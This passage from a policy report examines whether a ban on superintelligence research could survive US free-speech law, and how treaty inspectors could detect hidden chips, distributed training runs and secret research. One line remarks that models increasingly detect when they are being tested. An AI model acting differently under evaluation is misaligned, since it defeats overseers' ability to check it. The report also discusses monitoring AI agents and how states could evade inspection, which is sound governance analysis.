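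No general control on model parameters appears to have replaced 4E091. US policy debate since then has mostly been about chips, and in January 2026 Commerce eased its policy on selling some of them to China. The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (US Congress, 2026), a bipartisan Senate bill, would restrict exports of "weaponizable" technology to high-risk actors, and it went to the banking committee on 30 April. That June, Commerce made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to two models. It named the models but set no threshold that other developers could check their own models against.

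### Stopping an article about the hydrogen bomb

A government order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint. American courts presume such orders are unconstitutional and are more suspicious of them than of punishment after publication, because nobody can judge the value of an article that never appears. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in the majority wrote that they weren't convinced publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.

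In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government came closer to meeting that standard. Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance, had used public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants to work out how a hydrogen bomb is put together. *The Progressive* magazine planned to publish his article. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which covers even privately created information and lets officials ask a court to stop its disclosure.

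Judge Robert Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster, though he accepted that it wasn't a do-it-yourself guide. He weighed a delay in publishing against the risk of nuclear war and barred the magazine from publishing the disputed parts. The order lasted about six months. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from an amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November.

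No appeals court ruled on Warren's decision, so it binds nobody else, but it shows that a judge may stop publication of technical information if the danger is enormous and Congress has passed a specific law. The government would have a harder case against an AI paper. Everyone agreed on what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas a judge reading about a new optimiser would have to accept a long chain of predictions about what other people might build with it. Hansen's letter also shows that an injunction against one publisher achieves little when outsiders can work out the same information.

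### Encryption code in court

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the early 1990s. The government told him that he needed an arms export licence to publish the source code, and he sued in 1995. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*. The Commerce Department ran the controls by then, and the majority held that its licensing scheme was a prior restraint on scientific expression that gave officials too much discretion, did not set a firm deadline for every decision and did not provide for proper review by a court.

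The majority in the Bernstein case limited its ruling to source code in this setting, and the court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, which they never did. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and a lower court dismissed the remaining dispute in 2003 after officials said they wouldn't enforce the rules against Bernstein's work. The case therefore didn't settle whether code is speech, although people often cite it as if it did.

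Peter Junger, who taught computer law in Cleveland, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for his students. Officials said he could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but would need a licence to export it electronically. The regulations still make a version of this distinction. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a ruling that still stands, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what the code can do, and returned the case to a lower court without deciding whether the licensing rules were valid.

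In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges reasoned that the order targeted what the program did on a computer, not the ideas it expressed.

Model parameters are further from ordinary speech than any of these programs. A programmer could read Snuffle and learn a method from it, but nobody can read hundreds of billions of numbers that way. Researchers who study models' internals could still argue that parameters carry scientific information. No appeals court appears to have decided the question, although *Corley* suggests that the government could more easily restrict parameters than the paper describing how a developer produced them.

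### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 comes closest to a general power to silence private researchers. If a defence agency concludes that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the applicant to keep it secret, even if the government had no part in the work. An order lasts for a year, and officials can renew it indefinitely. Inventors can ask for compensation, but those who knowingly ignore an order can lose the right to a patent and spend up to two years in prison. Around 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

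In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order covering an encryption device he had designed. The university protested, and the government lifted the order within about two months. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the US National Security Agency (NSA) before publishing them.

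The Act has an obvious weakness for AI methods because it depends on a patent application. A company that keeps its training method as a trade secret never files one, and neither does someone who posts the method online. Mathematical results usually can't be patented. The Act could therefore silence an inventor who follows the rules and hopes to sell her invention, but miss most of the people a superintelligence ban is meant to stop.

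### A pause in code-breaking research

In 2026 the NSA reportedly got AI companies to stop some research without using any of these laws. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They thought they could plausibly break it with enough computation, though they hadn't done so. The administration asked them to pause. One fear was that China might steal the work.

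Two anonymous sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, said that all three companies did so. Google's cryptography research had come to a near standstill in November, and one source said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that everyone had complied. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, reported them promptly to the government and restricted access to the findings. They didn't mention a pause, but said that they would not publish their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

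The NSA is also considering lasting rules, according to Geo News. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see significant code-breaking results first, and companies would limit customers' ability to look for weaknesses. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements, or who would enforce them. One source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work because officials had classified it. A clearance requirement would shut out most foreigners unless officials granted exemptions, whereas deemed-export rules let a company apply for a licence to share information with a particular foreigner.

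The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the 2012 Turing Award, argued against slowing such research the day before the companies issued their statement. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that people who find a serious weakness should disclose it carefully, so that others have time to repair their systems, but she distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many capable people have tried to break it, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but her view of how the field earns trust is common among cryptographers.

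A pause could also use up much of the American lead. One source told Reuters that it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. The comparison is rough because the 90-day estimates cover AI models in general, not code-breaking. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless said that the government was right to decide how companies conduct such work and who sees the results.

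Only part of Goldwasser's argument applies to superintelligence. Weaknesses in old encryption exist whether or not anyone finds them, and companies can switch to newer systems without them, but a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model isn't a flaw that other people can repair. Her point about containment applies equally to AI methods, and perhaps more so, because many more people work on them.

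The pause also shows that officials can stop research quickly when a few companies do most of it and are willing to cooperate. But no public rule defines which work had to stop or when it may resume. A researcher who objected would have trouble challenging the pause in court. If the companies agreed freely, there was no government order to challenge. But if officials threatened them, a challenger could cite *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech.

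### A ban that leaves publication free

A ban could exempt publication in two ways. If drafters copied the exclusion for fundamental research, a laboratory could make a forbidden experiment legal by planning to publish the results, which would defeat the purpose of the ban. Drafters could instead exempt only the paper, so that a researcher who trained a model illegally could go to prison for the training but not for describing it.

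The second version would still restrain the leading companies, which keep most of their best methods secret and need large experiments. It would do much less about methods that take only a few chips to discover, because universities could go on finding and publishing them. Anyone could then combine these methods in a training run below the legal limit, and governments would have to keep lowering that limit.

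How long such a ban would work depends on how much researchers can discover with small experiments. If they can discover very little, a ban that left publication free could last a long time. If the most important ideas can be found this way, the ban would work for a few years, which might still be worth having if governments used them to negotiate something stronger or to make AI safer.

### A ban that covers publication

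Scher and colleagues would include publishing and teaching in the help that governments must prevent. A treaty wouldn't exempt the United States from its own Constitution, since the Supreme Court refused in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) to let an international agreement override constitutional rights. A requirement that researchers get permission before publishing anything that might advance AI would very probably fail in court, because it would cover a great deal of ordinary science and officials would be guessing at a danger several steps away. The lack of a deadline for answering researchers' questions would weaken the requirement further, for much the same reason the *Bernstein* panel gave.

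Congress could instead punish people after they publish. This would avoid the special rule against prior restraint, but a law that singles out papers for their subject would still have to be narrow and serve a compelling purpose. Few purposes are more compelling than preventing human extinction, but the government would have difficulty proving that a particular paper on, say, a better optimiser contributed to that danger, and that no milder measure would be enough.

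Private advice is easier to restrict than publication. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even about peaceful activities. The ban covered only work done with a group or under its direction, so people could still speak independently. By analogy, Congress could probably forbid an engineer from advising a project she knew to be training a prohibited model. The analogy is imperfect because the case concerned designated foreign organisations, and the Court was careful not to extend its ruling to domestic ones.

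Officials could also get researchers to agree to restrictions. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to let the agency review his writing before publication. The government could ask for similar promises from people who see classified AI work, and perhaps from universities that accept certain grants. Its legal position would be weaker if it demanded them from every AI company as a condition of a charter, because courts limit the government's power to make people give up constitutional rights to get permission to do business.

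A narrow ban on publication might survive a court challenge. It could cover the parameters of models above the legal limit and working code that lets AI agents build a successor, both of which are closer to the DVD program than to a journal article. Officials would have a few days to object, and would then have to prove the danger to a judge. The Supreme Court required similar safeguards for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Such a law could make it illegal to post a finished system, but the student with the 20% better optimiser could still publish.

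## Can violations be detected?

Published papers are easy to find, but governments enforcing a ban on superintelligence would mostly be looking for concealed work. How much of that work leaves evidence depends on which act the law prohibits.

| Boundary | What an inspector could look for | What would probably stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test results, if the developer hands over the model | Models that the developer doesn't declare |
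| Size of training runs | Buildings, power use, chip purchases | Runs on small or scattered groups of chips |
| Research on methods | Code, experiment records, staff who talk | Ideas, proofs and small experiments |
| AI that improves AI | Logs of what agents did | Agents running on undeclared chips |
| Release and use | The product itself | Use inside the developer's own organisation |

### Finding the chips

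An H100 uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, and nearly all of that becomes heat. Ten thousand H100s and their supporting equipment draw about 10 megawatts and need a large cooling plant. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100s are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

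Koopmanschap and Barten also expect detection to get much harder below about 10,000 chips. They rely on a test of a program that recognises data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is a single small test, and intelligence agencies may do better. It is still plausible that smaller sites are much harder to detect, because the cooling equipment at a 1,000-chip site looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as a 100-chip site.

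Deliberate concealment makes the search even harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Sales records help investigators find such sites. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unexplained. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

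How much a hidden site matters depends on the cap on training compute. Under the chip-speed assumptions in MIRI's draft, a site with 10,000 H100s would pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, and one with 100 would pass it in about four months. The larger site would need more than three years to reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷. Satellites and sales records could therefore do little to enforce a low cap but much to enforce a high one, at least until better training methods make smaller clusters a concern.

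The draft's register of clusters larger than sixteen H100s would help with smaller sites. It would list each cluster's location and the type and number of its chips, with serial numbers where available. Governments would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

The draft's 120-day deadline for finding all these clusters looks unrealistic. Under the timetable in its own appendix, governments would monitor sites above 10,000 chips on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100, but would have two years for the smallest. Most of the world's AI chips are in a few large sites, so the early stages would cover the bulk of them, but someone planning a small hidden project would have the most time before monitoring began.

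### Checking what declared chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check that the chips are running existing models rather than training new ones. Article VII proposes cameras, on-site inspectors, measurements of power use and network traffic, and limits on the connections between chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how such checks could fit together. The owner of a data centre declares what its chips did, including the code and data. Inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts of that work on chips they trust and compare the results. Meters estimate the site's total computation, and the declared jobs have to add up to that amount. The reruns would happen on secure machines that report only whether the owner complied, so inspectors would never see the model's parameters.

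The meters are never exact. If they are accurate to within 5% at a site with 100,000 H100s, the work of 5,000 chips could go unexplained. Those chips would pass MIRI's limit in a little over two days, though they would need more than six years to reach Aguirre's. Baker and colleagues limit their study to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly because smaller violations could fall within the margin of error. MIRI's threshold of sixteen chips is far below that scale.

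Much of the equipment doesn't exist yet either. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work alone:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that read the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Scher and colleagues expect a determined government could get round the three technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress. They think chip features that could withstand covert tampering by a state are two to five years away. Until then, the draft would require owners to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check adequately.

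A government is unlikely to give foreign inspectors full access to a military site. Article VII lets the technical body reduce inspectors' physical access to sensitive facilities and rely more on automated checks. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that states which keep inspectors out of military data centres may also keep them out of classified AI research programmes. A government that wanted to cheat would have a reason to do so in these places, because inspectors could not enter them.

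### Training across many sites

Developers usually keep their chips together because standard training requires the chips to exchange data constantly. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for a while before combining their results, so ordinary internet connections are enough.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a simulation study for MIRI, concludes that developers could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold using sites too small to register, though less efficiently than at a single site. The simulations go well beyond what anybody has demonstrated. The largest published run using the main family of distributed training methods used just under half of the 10²⁴ FLOP that MIRI would allow. MIRI's draft sets a sixteen-chip limit partly to make such training impractical, but Rahman, a colleague of the drafters, thinks the limit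 no longer does so.

Monitoring internet traffic probably wouldn't be enough to detect violations. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that the volume and destinations of the data might reveal a training run scattered across many sites, but this pattern would be hard to see unless competing cloud companies shared information about their customers. Rahman has more confidence in chip registers, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Scattered training wastes computation, so it requires more chips in total, and a good register makes those chips hard to obtain. He would also require owners to register clusters based on memory as well as speed.

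Future chips might report their own locations. A chip that responds within a few thousandths of a second to a signal from a server in a known location can't be far from that server, because the signal can't travel faster than light. If thousands of chips stopped responding at once, inspectors would have reason to investigate.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, rejects this approach. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, he regards AI computation as just distributed computing and thinks governing it would take an unrealistic degree of control over the world's computers. He may be right about home computers if methods keep improving. But for now, a handful of companies make nearly all the chips that matter, so governments can track new ones. The million or so older chips that nobody has accounted for are a more immediate problem.

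### What hidden research leaves behind

Research on methods can be nearly impossible to detect. Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s, which was enough computing power to develop about half of the innovations in two leading models. A mathematician working on a proof leaves even less evidence.

He suggests looking for the results of secret research instead. Suppose a secret team discovers a much better training method on a small cluster. To get the full benefit, the team needs a large training run, and inspectors watch the large clusters. It would have to submit its training code, and a reviewer would notice a method that appears neither on the treaty's approved list nor in the published literature. The team would then have to explain where the method came from. If its declared chips had never run the experiments needed to develop the method, somebody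 probably ran them elsewhere.

This would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a violation. The developer might have worked the method out on paper or hired someone from a country outside the treaty. The check also doesn't work against a team that uses only its own hidden chips or keeps its runs too small for inspectors to monitor.

Inspectors could also find clues by testing models, since Article XIII would let the technical body evaluate those trained within the limits. If a new model did much better than others of its size trained with the same listed methods, somebody might have secretly improved the methods. But researchers can't predict a model's abilities well enough to be sure that a good score is suspicious, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

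### Watching the people

Scher and colleagues estimate that governments would have to watch about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors named by six leading developers, then raised the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't publish adequate lists. The critical group may number only in the hundreds. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and between a few million and tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

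Interviewing everyone twice a year would take about 40 interviews each working day for 5,000 people, 560 for the 70,000 conference attendees, and 80,000 for ten million people. Which group inspectors need to interview depends on what a dangerous discovery requires. If it requires large experiments, governments can concentrate on the few thousand people with access to large clusters. If a student with a few chips could make one, even the 70,000 attendees would be too few to interview.

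Article IX would have each country set up an agency that knows its researchers and tells them the rules. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, with someone from the researcher's own government in the room. They could also monitor where these people work. If thirty specialists in language models all took jobs at the same small logistics firm, that would be a reason to investigate. The International Science and Technology Center is a less adversarial precedent. From 1994, it helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful work.

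Auditors could also work full-time inside the riskiest organisations. The US nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor at an AI laboratory would have a harder job, because a research programme changes more from month to month than a reactor does.

Some of the methods Scher lists, including lie detectors and monitoring software on researchers' work devices, would be hard on honest people. He concedes that scientists have not shown lie detectors to be reliable for screening. A lie detector that wrongly flagged 2% of honest people would produce 1,400 false suspects among the 70,000. Scher warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression, and he regards whistleblower programmes as much less intrusive.

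Article X would cancel any contract that stopped an employee from reporting a violation, forbid retaliation, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher would consider paying them too. The US financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Because an employer may be watching, Baker and colleagues would have every relevant employee make regular visits of the same length to an office that the inspectors control, so the employer couldn't tell which of them had talked.

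A credible tip could lead to a challenge inspection, in which the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors into a suspected site. But the draft allows at most 20 such inspections per country each year, and each needs the consent of both the United States and China. Article X makes no exception when one of them is under suspicion, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters took as their model, gives the inspected country no right of refusal, although no member has ever requested such an inspection. A veto would at least look suspicious, and the other country would still have its own intelligence.

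### When agents do the research

Whistleblowing works best when many people know the secret. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, released in 2023. If each of them had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would is:

1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94%

For a team of ten people who leave most of the work to AI agents, the chance of detection is about 10%, though the real odds depend on how carefully a government picks and watches its staff. The Soviet biological weapons programme involved far more than ten people and ran for over a decade before a defector described it.

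Baker and colleagues point out that even a highly automated project would need people to order the work, and to build and repair the data centre. They also raise the possibility of training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheating government could have people remove that training, but those people would then know about the violation.

Scher thinks automating AI research changes what inspectors should look for. A secret project now needs both experts and chips, and either could reveal it. Once AI systems can do the research, such a project will need only chips and a capable model. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so governments that watched only people would already miss much of the work.

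Inspectors could instead monitor the agents, using software that reads what agents write and flags research on training methods. Governments could also restrict chips to approved models that can't or won't do such research. This monitoring would have to cover nearly every cluster, because agents can do useful work on relatively few chips. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), many small sites running models could together rival one large site, even if each was too small to detect. The paper's fallback is to build controls into the chips, but the technology for that isn't ready.

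### Rules that rivals could check

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were too hard to detect. The same reasoning would favour a limit on very large training runs as the main rule between states that distrust each other. Each side could look for the other's large sites from space, track new chips from the factory, and send inspectors to declared data centres. A limit as low as MIRI's would require states to trust each other much more, because a hidden cluster of 100 chips could exceed it within months.

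Rival states could easily check a ban on releasing open-weight models, since anyone can see what is available to download. But neither side would learn from such a ban what the other was building in private. A treaty limit on capabilities would have the same weakness, because governments can't test models they don't know exist. They might test each other's declared models without seeing the parameters, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic.

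Restrictions on research methods and on AI that improves AI are easiest to enforce within one country. A government can put auditors in its own companies, search their records with a warrant, protect whistleblowers and prosecute managers who lie. These measures are much harder to apply to its own army, and a foreign government can use hardly any of them. The United States could reasonably expect to enforce a rule against unsupervised self-improvement at Anthropic or OpenAI. It would have little assurance that a Chinese military laboratory was following the same rule, beyond what spies and defectors reported.

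For small experiments and theoretical work, governments would depend mostly on researchers' own sense of what is acceptable. Biologists set a precedent in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms. The guidelines ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. AI researchers could similarly refuse to work on certain methods, and journals and funders could refuse to support them. That would make it harder for a secret project to recruit, and make its members more likely to report it. But it would do little to stop a small group that had sixteen chips and thought the danger was exaggerated.
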